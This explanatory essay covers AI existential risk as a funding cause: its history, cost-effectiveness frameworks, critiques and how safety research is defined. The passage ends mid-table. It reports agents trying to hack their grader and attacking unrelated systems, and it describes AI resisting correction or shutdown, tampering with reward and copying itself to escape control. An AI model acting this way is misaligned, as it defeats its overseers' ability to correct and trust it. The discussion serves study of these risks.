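# Raising Public Awareness of AI Risk and Funding Safety Research

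## The worry about advanced AI and two responses to it

Some philanthropists, researchers and campaigners treat the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a *cause area*, a problem on which they concentrate money and work because they expect to do an unusual amount of good there. They mainly fund research that might make AI systems safe and campaigns to make the public and politicians aware of the danger. The research first received substantial funding in 2015. Several of the first people to worry about AI doubted that publicity was worth their time, and some of them made it a priority only in 2023.

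People worried about advanced AI most fear existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of their arguments concern superintelligence, an AI that would greatly exceed human ability in virtually all domains, but some of the dangers don't require an AI that powerful.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

The simpler possibility is misuse, in which the AI system does what its user wants and the user intends harm. Carrying out a serious cyberattack or making a dangerous pathogen takes skills that few people have, and most of those people do not want to do harm. An AI system that supplies the skills on request weakens this protection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of the technology his company sells.

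A catastrophe could also happen without anyone intending harm. Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They adjust a vast number of internal values until the system's output scores well on a large set of examples and tasks. High scores are good evidence of how the system will behave in situations that resemble its training, but weaker evidence of how it will behave in new ones. A system can also score well for the wrong reason, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Researchers use *alignment* to mean making a system pursue what its designers and users intend, including in situations outside its training.

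Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small group at Oxford University, formalised two reasons to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent system would do what people meant (Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal, so a system could understand what people want without wanting it too. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals call for similar intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. A system with a harmless-looking goal could therefore have a reason to resist correction. If it were also much more capable than the people trying to correct it, they might not be able to try again after a failed attempt.

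This reasoning is abstract. It gives no probability, and it depends on the assumption that advanced AI will consist of agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps. Eric Drexler, another FHI researcher, questioned that assumption in 2019. He argued that many tasks don't require a goal-directed agent, and that companies would be more likely to build collections of AI services. Sandberg thinks Drexler anticipated much of what happened later with language models, but companies have since built agents as well.

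Some of those agents have misbehaved outside the laboratory. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the software platform Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with OpenAI, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast goes beyond the incident itself, which supports the narrower claim that agents can collectively pursue goals nobody gave them. Amodei adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic, and this admission about his own company carries more weight than his claims about a competitor.

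Competition makes both dangers harder to manage. In a paper that Sandberg summarises, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI projects and found that a winner-takes-all contest can push competitors to put speed ahead of caution. Today's competitors are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of their effort goes into capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims instead to lower the chance that these systems cause serious harm.

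### Small institutes with doubts about publicity

The organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first in this field, and it began by trying to speed AI up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded it in 2000 on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into the question and decided he had been completely wrong. MIRI, by its own account, turned to the alignment problem around 2003.

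Bostrom, a philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 with money from the writer and entrepreneur James Martin. The university set it up to run for three years. At first it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on some less relevant projects to pay the bills. Much of their work was *field-building*, which means recruiting, training and supporting people so that more of them work on a problem.

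Both groups attracted attention easily. MIRI's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, brought its ideas to thousands of people. FHI's subjects appealed to journalists, and its members often worried about getting too much coverage. Sandberg writes that the coverage took up their time and sometimes set off "cascades of misunderstanding". One British headline advertised for "three boffins" to save the world from an AI apocalypse.

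Yudkowsky had a more strategic reason for reserve. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished strategies that depend on winning over a majority from those that a small group can carry out with its own resources. He warned that building a political movement takes years and enormous effort, and that history books record the few that succeeded. He thought small-group strategies were ordinarily more plausible.

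MIRI acted on a similar judgement five years later, when it announced that it would put much less effort into public outreach and concentrate on mathematical research (MIRI, 2013). It was unsure whether additional outreach had much value, and it thought FHI and a new centre at Cambridge could do the job with a prestige that MIRI lacked. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) continued the move away from outreach. Neither plan gives the danger of publicity as a reason for cutting back.

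### A bestseller and the first large grants

In 2009 Bostrom was writing a book about existential risk in general. The chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. For many readers outside the field, it was the first full statement of the case for worrying about advanced AI.

Funding soon followed. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit less than a year old, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. The entrepreneur Elon Musk took part and then gave $10 million for a research programme. CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre, announced the gift on 15 January and said that most of it would go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics.

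FLI planned to award about $6 million of this in a first round. The round drew nearly 300 applicants, and on 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in planned awards (Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The projects ranged from methods for learning human preferences by observing behaviour to a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control.

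Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000, which accounts for the difference between $6 million and $7 million. That March it had named risks from AI a priority cause, which it described as risks of "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents", the same two dangers described above. Its staff reviewed the applications with a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who would later lead Anthropic, and concluded that good proposals would be turned down for lack of money.

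Their explanation is a useful early example of reasoning about *additionality*, the part of a result that would not have happened without the grant. They thought FLI was very unlikely to have been able to fund the extra projects by itself, partly because Musk had required it to spend his money evenly over three years, which left a surplus whenever a project ran for only one or two. They also thought it fairly likely that some of the researchers would have found money elsewhere. They made the grant anyway because they wanted the field's first formal competition to go well and good applicants to be willing to stay in the field.

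Open Philanthropy was also more worried than MIRI about attracting attention. It thought any work in the field might draw attention and raise the chance of counterproductive regulation, though on balance it expected grants like this one to lower that chance. Some people in the field have since made a different complaint, that the early alarm helped bring OpenAI into existence. FLI was worried about its image as well. A new *Terminator* film opened in the week of the announcement, and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told the press that the *Terminator* scenario "distracts from the real issues".

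### The statements of 2023 and the turn to the public

For several more years, the people concerned about AI mostly did not try to change the pace of its development. Grace (2022) wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* for the research group AI Impacts. She noted that her part of the safety community had little interest in actively slowing AI down, and she thought this was a mistake. The essay was published on 22 December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT was released.

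Three months later, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, made almost exactly that demand. It called for every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. The signatories stressed that they did not want to halt AI development in general. The letter also called for public funding of technical safety research, so it combined the cause's two main activities.

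The dangers it listed ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to loss of control of civilisation. AI campaigners often separate worries such as loss of control from *present harms*, the damage that AI already does through such things as biased decisions, deepfakes and misinformation.

Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March. They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories begins with Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The total later reached 31,810, but the frontier labs did not pause.

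The second appeal that spring was one sentence long and much less demanding. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center did not ask for a pause, a law or money. It wanted to make the subject easier to raise. In the preamble, part of which appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it explained that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the gravest risks.

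The statement was notable mainly for who signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of three frontier labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. Endorsing a sentence about priorities was probably easier for a chief executive than endorsing a moratorium on the company's main product, so the lab heads' signatures are better evidence of what they were willing to say about the danger than of what they were willing to do.

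The reaction to all this gave MIRI a reason to reverse its 2013 policy. Its leaders had already conceded in 2020 that their main research push had "largely failed". Now they found the public and politicians more receptive than they had expected. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader opened by asking participants for their probability of doom. During 2023 MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research, though it rated even this plan very unlikely to succeed. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and lab decision-makers were scarcer than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

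By 2024 MIRI's stated objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and its plans included "a short, powerful book for general audiences". In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, subtitled "why superhuman AI would kill us all". Yudkowsky had advised against counting on a mass movement in 2008, but he was now trying to start one. Also in 2025, the Future of Life Institute went beyond a six-month pause and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. That statement has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

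### The labs' own calls to slow down

In 2026 some of the loudest warnings came from inside the industry. In January Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. By the summer Amodei was writing, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now wrote most of the software at the leading AI companies.

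Then in September Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. One reason he gave was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. The other was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that progress had sped up drastically since roughly that summer.

Amodei argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and studying them for such faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair answer to anyone who wanted the pause for alignment research, but a weaker one to the letter itself, whose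 signatories wanted the six months for writing rules and arranging independent audits. Amodei's own first step is a kind of audit, in which outside evaluators would work inside each frontier lab with access much like an employee's. He has committed Anthropic to it.

Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported on 12 September that Altman and Musk had endorsed the call within days. The slowdown, however, comes in the later steps of Amodei's plan. Companies in democratic countries would agree on limits among themselves, some of which would be legally difficult without government help, and an understanding with authoritarian governments would follow. On 14 September, Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the labs' agreement a rare moment and added that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

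## Why AI risk is treated as a cause worth funding

The heads of the leading AI companies now call the technology dangerous, but a donor with a limited budget also needs a reason to spend the next dollar on AI rather than on malaria or climate change. The usual criteria are importance, neglectedness and tractability. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed them around 2013 at the project that became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt quantified them in late 2014. The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or work.

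### The formula

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours explains the quantitative version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Importance is the good done for each percent of the problem solved. Tractability is the percentage solved for each percentage rise in the resources devoted to the problem. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar raises those resources. Multiplied together, they give:

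good done / extra dollar = (good done / % solved) × (% solved / % rise in resources) × (% rise in resources / extra dollar)

Multiplying the three ratios cancels the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Nobody can estimate that quantity directly, but the hope is that people can estimate each ratio.

The last part depends only on how much others already spend. Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of a field's budget solves another 1% of its problem. A field that receives $50 million a year needs another $50 million to solve that 1%, while a field that receives $1 billion needs another $1 billion. If the two problems are otherwise alike, an extra dollar does 20 times as much good in the smaller field. Economists call these returns logarithmic. If the share solved grows as k × ln(R), where R is the budget,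 an extra dollar adds k/R.

80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish in roughly this way because people take the best opportunities first. Mathematics provides some evidence for this. *Most problems don't differ dramatically in tractability (under certain assumptions)* points out that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, although the number of mathematicians has grown exponentially. A very young field may be an exception, since its first few researchers can make the next ones more productive.

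A second illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that solving AI safety would remove a 10% chance of human extinction, that the field receives $100 million a year, and that doubling this for a year would solve 1% of the problem. The extra $100 million would then lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives in expectation, at $12.50 each. If the true effect were a hundred times smaller, saving a life would still cost only $1,250. Although 80,000 Hours advises against relying on absolute figures of this kind, the example shows why people who accept the framework can be quite pessimistic about each input and still want to fund the work.

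### What experts' probabilities are worth

Open Philanthropy's early case for the importance of AI risk rested on the size of the stakes, not on catastrophe being likely. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 investigation, its staff called many aspects of the danger highly uncertain. They argued that this uncertainty was itself a reason to prepare, because the danger was plausible and the stakes were extremely large. In a 2016 post with the same main title, Karnofsky put at least a 10% chance on "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected the results to be good on the whole and doubted that a catastrophic accident was very likely, but he ranked the cause highly because the stakes were enormous enough to make even a modest probability important.

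AI Impacts has since asked thousands of AI researchers for their own probabilities. In 2023 the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, and on one version of the question it was 10%. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in *Scientific American*, objected to the framing of the questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that every respondent answered two of four differently worded versions, and that the versions got similar answers. This rules out one badly worded question as the source of the number, but the respondents may still have had no good way to estimate the probability, and people in that position may well settle on something small and round.

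Other evidence suggests that many of them had not thought about the matter for long. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience of machine learning. About 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, though it is one of the main reasons for expecting an advanced AI to resist correction. The least worried respondents knew the least about such concepts, and Field suggests that safety advocates should begin by explaining them. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry have more reason to learn them. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

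In the same survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so sorting experts into believers and sceptics would be misleading.

A good forecasting record would make the probabilities more credible, but the available records are for easier questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group, many of them junior AI professionals, whose median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research skills were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to match humans would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy on next year's benchmark scores is some evidence that they understand the technology, but very little evidence that they can predict extinction. Individual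 experts' estimates range from 99% (Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (Yann LeCun), which suggests that they have no shared method. A donor can reasonably take the surveys as evidence that most researchers don't dismiss the danger, but should be wary of using the 5% estimate in calculations.

Some philosophers would reject multiplying probabilities by stakes even if the estimates were reliable, because they consider it fanaticism to let a tiny chance of an enormous gain dominate a decision. The chance that any one grant will prevent extinction is tiny, even if the risk of extinction is 5%. But one person's contribution to most large efforts is also very unlikely to decide the outcome, so this objection is weak on its own. It would be stronger if the entire field, even with generous funding, could barely reduce the risk.

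### Thorstad's challenge to the value of the future

Many advocates count future generations as well as people alive today. If humanity could last for millions of years, preventing its extinction seems worth astronomically more than reducing poverty now. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the ethics behind this claim but disputes the arithmetic, arguing that the claim weakens as the risk of extinction rises.

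In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value v, and humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in each. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, because humanity probably won't last much longer than that. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

If someone cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v/r, where v is the value of one century. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, which equals f × v. Because r cancels, halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and no such cut can be worth more than one century. If the intervention instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is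 high.

Thorstad then makes assumptions more favourable to the advocates. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth less than five times as much as the present century. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth little more than half as much as the present century.

The astronomical figures do hold up if humanity is living through a short "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to almost nothing. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human life. It assumes a risk of 20% per century while the perils last.

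| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk unconvincing. Writers who hope that humanity will grow wiser give few details. In one economic model, richer societies buy more safety, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the feared risks come from new technology. Colonies on other planets would help against asteroids but would do little against a hostile superintelligence.

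Thorstad deliberately leaves out one argument that matters a great deal for this cause, which is that a well-aligned superintelligence might end the time of perils by managing all the other risks. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of his argument from 2022, likewise limits its conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI. People who fear a badly aligned superintelligence often expect a well-aligned one to be this powerful, so they could reply to him this way. They would still have to show that such a system would keep the risk low for thousands of years, which is a bolder prediction than the claim that AI is dangerous.

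The criticism also does not refute the case based on people alive today. One century of human life has enormous value, and the eight million lives in the invented example above included nobody born later. Thorstad allows that some projects may be cost-effective enough to justify on those grounds, and told Vanderbilt University in 2023 that existential threats still deserve to be taken seriously. He gives an action that lowers the risk by a trillionth as an example of a poor investment. If advocates can't appeal to a near-infinite future, they have to show that their spending lowers the risk by much more than that.

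### Whether the field is still neglected

AI safety was clearly neglected in 2015, when MIRI and FHI each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Applicants to the Future of Life Institute's first grant competition that year asked for nearly $100 million, about 14 times what they received. Donors now give tens of millions of dollars a year, and the frontier labs have their own safety teams. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar achieves a twentieth as much once a field has grown from $5 million to $100 million a year. Neglect is therefore a much weaker reason to fund AI safety than it was in 2015, though the field is still tiny compared with global health, on which 80,000 Hours estimates the world spends about $300 billion a year.

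The formula's third term counts only the resources going to the problem, so it excludes spending on AI capabilities, even though that spending makes for a more dramatic comparison. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) notes that funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's figure. That investment does not increase the amount of research a safety grant can buy.

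Capabilities spending also brings the danger closer and produces new kinds of system for safety researchers to study, so a flat safety budget may be falling behind. Some of that spending pays for safety work, because a company loses customers if its product doesn't follow their instructions. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that the labs might eventually pursue all the useful lines of research and make his grants unnecessary. Labs seem most likely to pursue research that improves a product and least likely to pursue research that might show they should not release one, so the second kind probably remains neglected.

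A donor should also ask why others have not funded a problem. Few scientists try to prevent ageing, for example, partly because many believe it is too hard. 80,000 Hours therefore treats neglect as a good sign only when people neglect a problem for bad reasons. It also warns that anyone can make a problem look more neglected by defining it narrowly. "Preventing extinction by AI" receives far less money than "making AI reliable", although some of the same research serves both. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that effective altruists give neglect too much weight.

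### Whether money can reduce the risk

Tractability is usually the hardest of the three factors to judge because it requires a forecast. A charity that distributes bednets can draw on long experience of how many lives bednets save, but nobody has comparable experience of preventing AI catastrophes.

Karnofsky called tractability his biggest reservation. In 2016 he thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away, in which case early work "could easily be futile". He changed his mind partly because he had come to take seriously the possibility that it would arrive within 20 years, and partly because researchers described to him problems they could already work on. One concerned systems that learn by maximising a numerical reward, such as the score in an Atari game. A sufficiently capable system could get the highest reward by tampering with whatever reports the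 score, and then avoiding being switched off. It might look safe in every test until it became able to do this. Researchers could try to design a system that pursues the real goal rather than the reported score.

Ten years later, OpenAI agents did something close to what Karnofsky described when they tried to break into the program grading their work. He was right that the problem was real and that people could study it early, but the incident suggests that a decade of funded research may not have solved it.

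Open Philanthropy admitted in 2015 that it was hard to know in advance whether the research would reduce the risk. Its staff also saw that other people might do the most important work later, when the danger was closer and easier to understand, making the early work redundant. They still thought that building up a field could have benefits decades later. Today's donors have less reason to fear being too early, but they can't show how much the early funding achieved.

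A more general argument is that tractability rarely decides whether a problem is worth funding. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a version of the essay that gave the mathematics example, argues that one problem is unlikely to be a hundred times less tractable than another unless returns are far from logarithmic or nobody has a feasible plan of attack. Some people in the field think alignment is such an exception. MIRI lost faith in its main line of research, while Amodei has high hopes for another year or two of work, and neither has a measurement that would settle the question. A funder might reasonably pay for a trial just to find out who is right, but that reason would not justify an open-ended commitment.

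### Whether ordinary precautions would be enough

Some critics think AI could do terrible damage but see no need for a special effort against superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues collected arguments of this kind from interviews and opinion pieces, wrote them out as premises and conclusions, and tested them. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the critics' arguments were written out partly by someone who may not share their view.

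One argument against spending much on AI takeover scenarios is that AI can cause an existential catastrophe only if people build, use or regulate it badly. On this view, reducing human frailty, which includes ignorance and carelessness as well as malice, would reduce the risk, and society has good reasons to do that anyway.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research groups could each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when others combined their results. A defender of the argument can call this lack of coordination a human failing too. But if every technological disaster counts as human frailty, nobody can act on the advice to reduce frailty. Learning which failings matter most requires studying the disaster scenarios, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. In the OpenAI incident, whether one blames a careless company or agents with goals nobody gave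 them, someone still has to find out why the agents behaved as they did.

The paper's other reply, that society can pay for both approaches, will not satisfy a donor who has to choose between them. But the frailty argument gives that donor a reason to seriously consider dull measures, such as better regulation and more careful engineering, which would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

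According to the checkpoints argument, humanity will have many chances to stop before a superintelligence can do any harm. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues pointed out that a superintelligence would at first need people to supply its electricity and chips, and would want to keep them alive until machines could run the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and switch off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

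Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists. By definition, it would far surpass people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money, break into weapons systems and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to turn it off. This argument relies heavily on the definition. A system only somewhat more capable than its operators might fail at several of these things, and people might catch it. Experts disagree on this point too. In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, but the safety researchers surveyed disagreed strongly.

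Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system at all. Developers would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, although new abilities often surprise them. Competitors would also have to hold back together, and the paper cites the failure of the 2023 pause letter as evidence that this is difficult. The lab heads' recent endorsement of a slowdown is a better sign, but they have agreed to the principle more than to any limit. Even if the checkpoints exist, somebody has to develop tests that show when a system is dangerous and rules that make companies stop, so a donor who believes in checkpoints has a reason to fund both.

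## What counts as safety research

When donors fund safety research, other researchers have a reason to describe their own work that way. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists grant applications as one source of mislabelled work, along with public relations and reputation. A company can advertise an ordinary improvement to its model as progress on safety, and people tend to accept whatever a famous safety team publishes as safety research. A funder can therefore pay for capabilities research by mistake.

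One test of whether work counts as safety research is whether it would lower the risk from AI by more than it raises that risk by speeding up capabilities. Researchers call work that passes this test *differential progress*. The test is needed because a general improvement in AI can both lower and raise risk. The AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of language models, which get better at avoiding harmful answers as they become more capable but may also get better at deceiving people.

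Another consideration is whether a company would do the work anyway because it makes money, which is again a question of additionality. If a lab would have paid for the project itself, a donation mostly saves the lab money, although it might produce the result sooner or get it published.

The last test is whether anyone could tell if the work had succeeded. Without some evidence to look for, a funder can't compare rival approaches or know when to stop. Applied strictly, this test would rule out theoretical work on problems nobody yet knows how to measure, so a funder might instead accept a clear statement of what would count as failure.

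### Reliability, fairness and security

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a request for proposals in technical AI safety, asked for research on "competent violations", cases in which a model skilfully pursues a goal that its developers tried to forbid. Open Philanthropy was not looking for cases in which a model merely makes something up, misunderstands the request or gets sidetracked, because it expected such mistakes to fade as models became more capable.

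One useful way to separate safety research from work on product reliability is to ask whether a problem would go away as systems became more capable. A more capable agent would probably be less likely to misread an instruction and delete the wrong file. But an agent that tries to break into the program grading its work, as OpenAI's agents did, would become more dangerous with more ability. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix unreliable products. This distinction depends on a prediction about which failures will go away, and it doesn't rank them by severity. A mistake could still be disastrous if the system controlled a power grid.

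Research on bias and fairness differs from the work in this cause area mainly because most of it addresses present harms, such as a system treating loan applicants differently by race. A funder worried about catastrophe has a reason to count this research separately, but no reason to assume it would fail the three tests.

Security research is harder to separate from safety research. Open Philanthropy's staff use "safety" for violations that nobody is trying to cause and "security" for those that an adversary provokes, and they said they cared more about the first kind. But a funder who excluded all work on adversaries would miss deliberate misuse, which is one of the two main routes to catastrophe. Customers already pay to have their data protected from thieves. The market is likely to undersupply work that stops a determined user from getting help with a pathogen, because it protects people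 who never bought the product.

### Training from human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers adjust the first model to produce answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. The method made language models more polite and better at following instructions, which also made them much easier to sell.

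Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers had to get the basic method working before they could study its deeper failures, such as models that mislead the people judging them. More ambitious proposals for alignment also use many of the same parts.

A critic in the comments replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought a free, convenient chat window mattered more, and that OpenAI could have got a similar effect by training the model on examples of good conversations. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". He took this as evidence that the alternatives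 to RLHF were much worse, but he was relying on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

The two were closer than they had sounded. The critic was comparing $10 billion with the $200 billion to $500 billion invested in AI in 2023, an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted this and guessed that it would bring forward artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work, by a week or two. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion was perhaps three to five times as harmful as typical AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general intelligence. He also worried about a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. These estimates are guesses, but they shift the disagreement from principle to the size of the effect.

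Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm by accelerating AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. Accounting for what companies would have done anyway reduces both the credit and the blame researchers deserve, but doesn't determine which is larger. For example, if companies would have developed RLHF two years later, its inventors deserve credit for two years of better-behaved models and blame for two years of faster commercial growth.

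RLHF is now standard practice, so a donor has little reason to pay for routine improvements to it. There is still much more reason to fund research on training a model when people can't tell a good answer from a convincing bad one.

### Whether useful safety work always helps capabilities

A more general objection is that the boundary doesn't exist. People want to use an AI system they can trust, so anything that makes it safer also makes it more valuable and attracts more investment. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, acknowledge tensions between progress and safety but argue that at their best they reinforce each other.

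The usual reply is that a project should be judged by its ratio of benefit to harm, so a side effect on capabilities doesn't disqualify it. For example, a project might lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points but bring dangerous AI a week closer. If losing a week of preparation raises the chance by 0.01 points, the benefit is ten times the harm. At that rate, losing half a year would raise the chance by 0.26 points, and the project would do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. A donor also needs to consider the size of the effect, since a project with an excellent ratio may still achieve almost nothing.

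Christiano expects the side effects to be small on average, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI and aren't trying to speed it up. That seems right as a starting assumption, though the argument over ChatGPT suggests a single technique can be an exception. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, also gives some evidence that safety work can do more than general progress does. It reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than gains in general capability would predict.

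Whether interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, counts as safety research can depend heavily on the project. A researcher who finds out why a model learns a task slowly may have found a way to train it faster. Finding signs that a model is hiding something from its developers mainly helps safety, and a company in a hurry to release the model may not want to hear about them. Researchers can check an explanation by altering the part of the model it concerns and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted. A successful check still wouldn't show that they had found everything dangerous, so a funder should ask how the explanation will be used.

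### The 2024 safetywashing study

Safety researchers often use benchmarks to show progress. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, tested whether supposed safety benchmarks measured anything other than general ability.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks that test ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores would not count for more.

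They then used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the 12 benchmarks along which the models differed most. If PC₁ is that list of weights, then:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. The models' scores ranged from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model.

Finally, they compared these scores with the same models' results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. At 100%, the models rank in the same order on ability and safety, at −100% the order is reversed, and at 0% the rankings are unrelated. The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark near that level is about as strongly correlated with general ability as another ability benchmark would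 be. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
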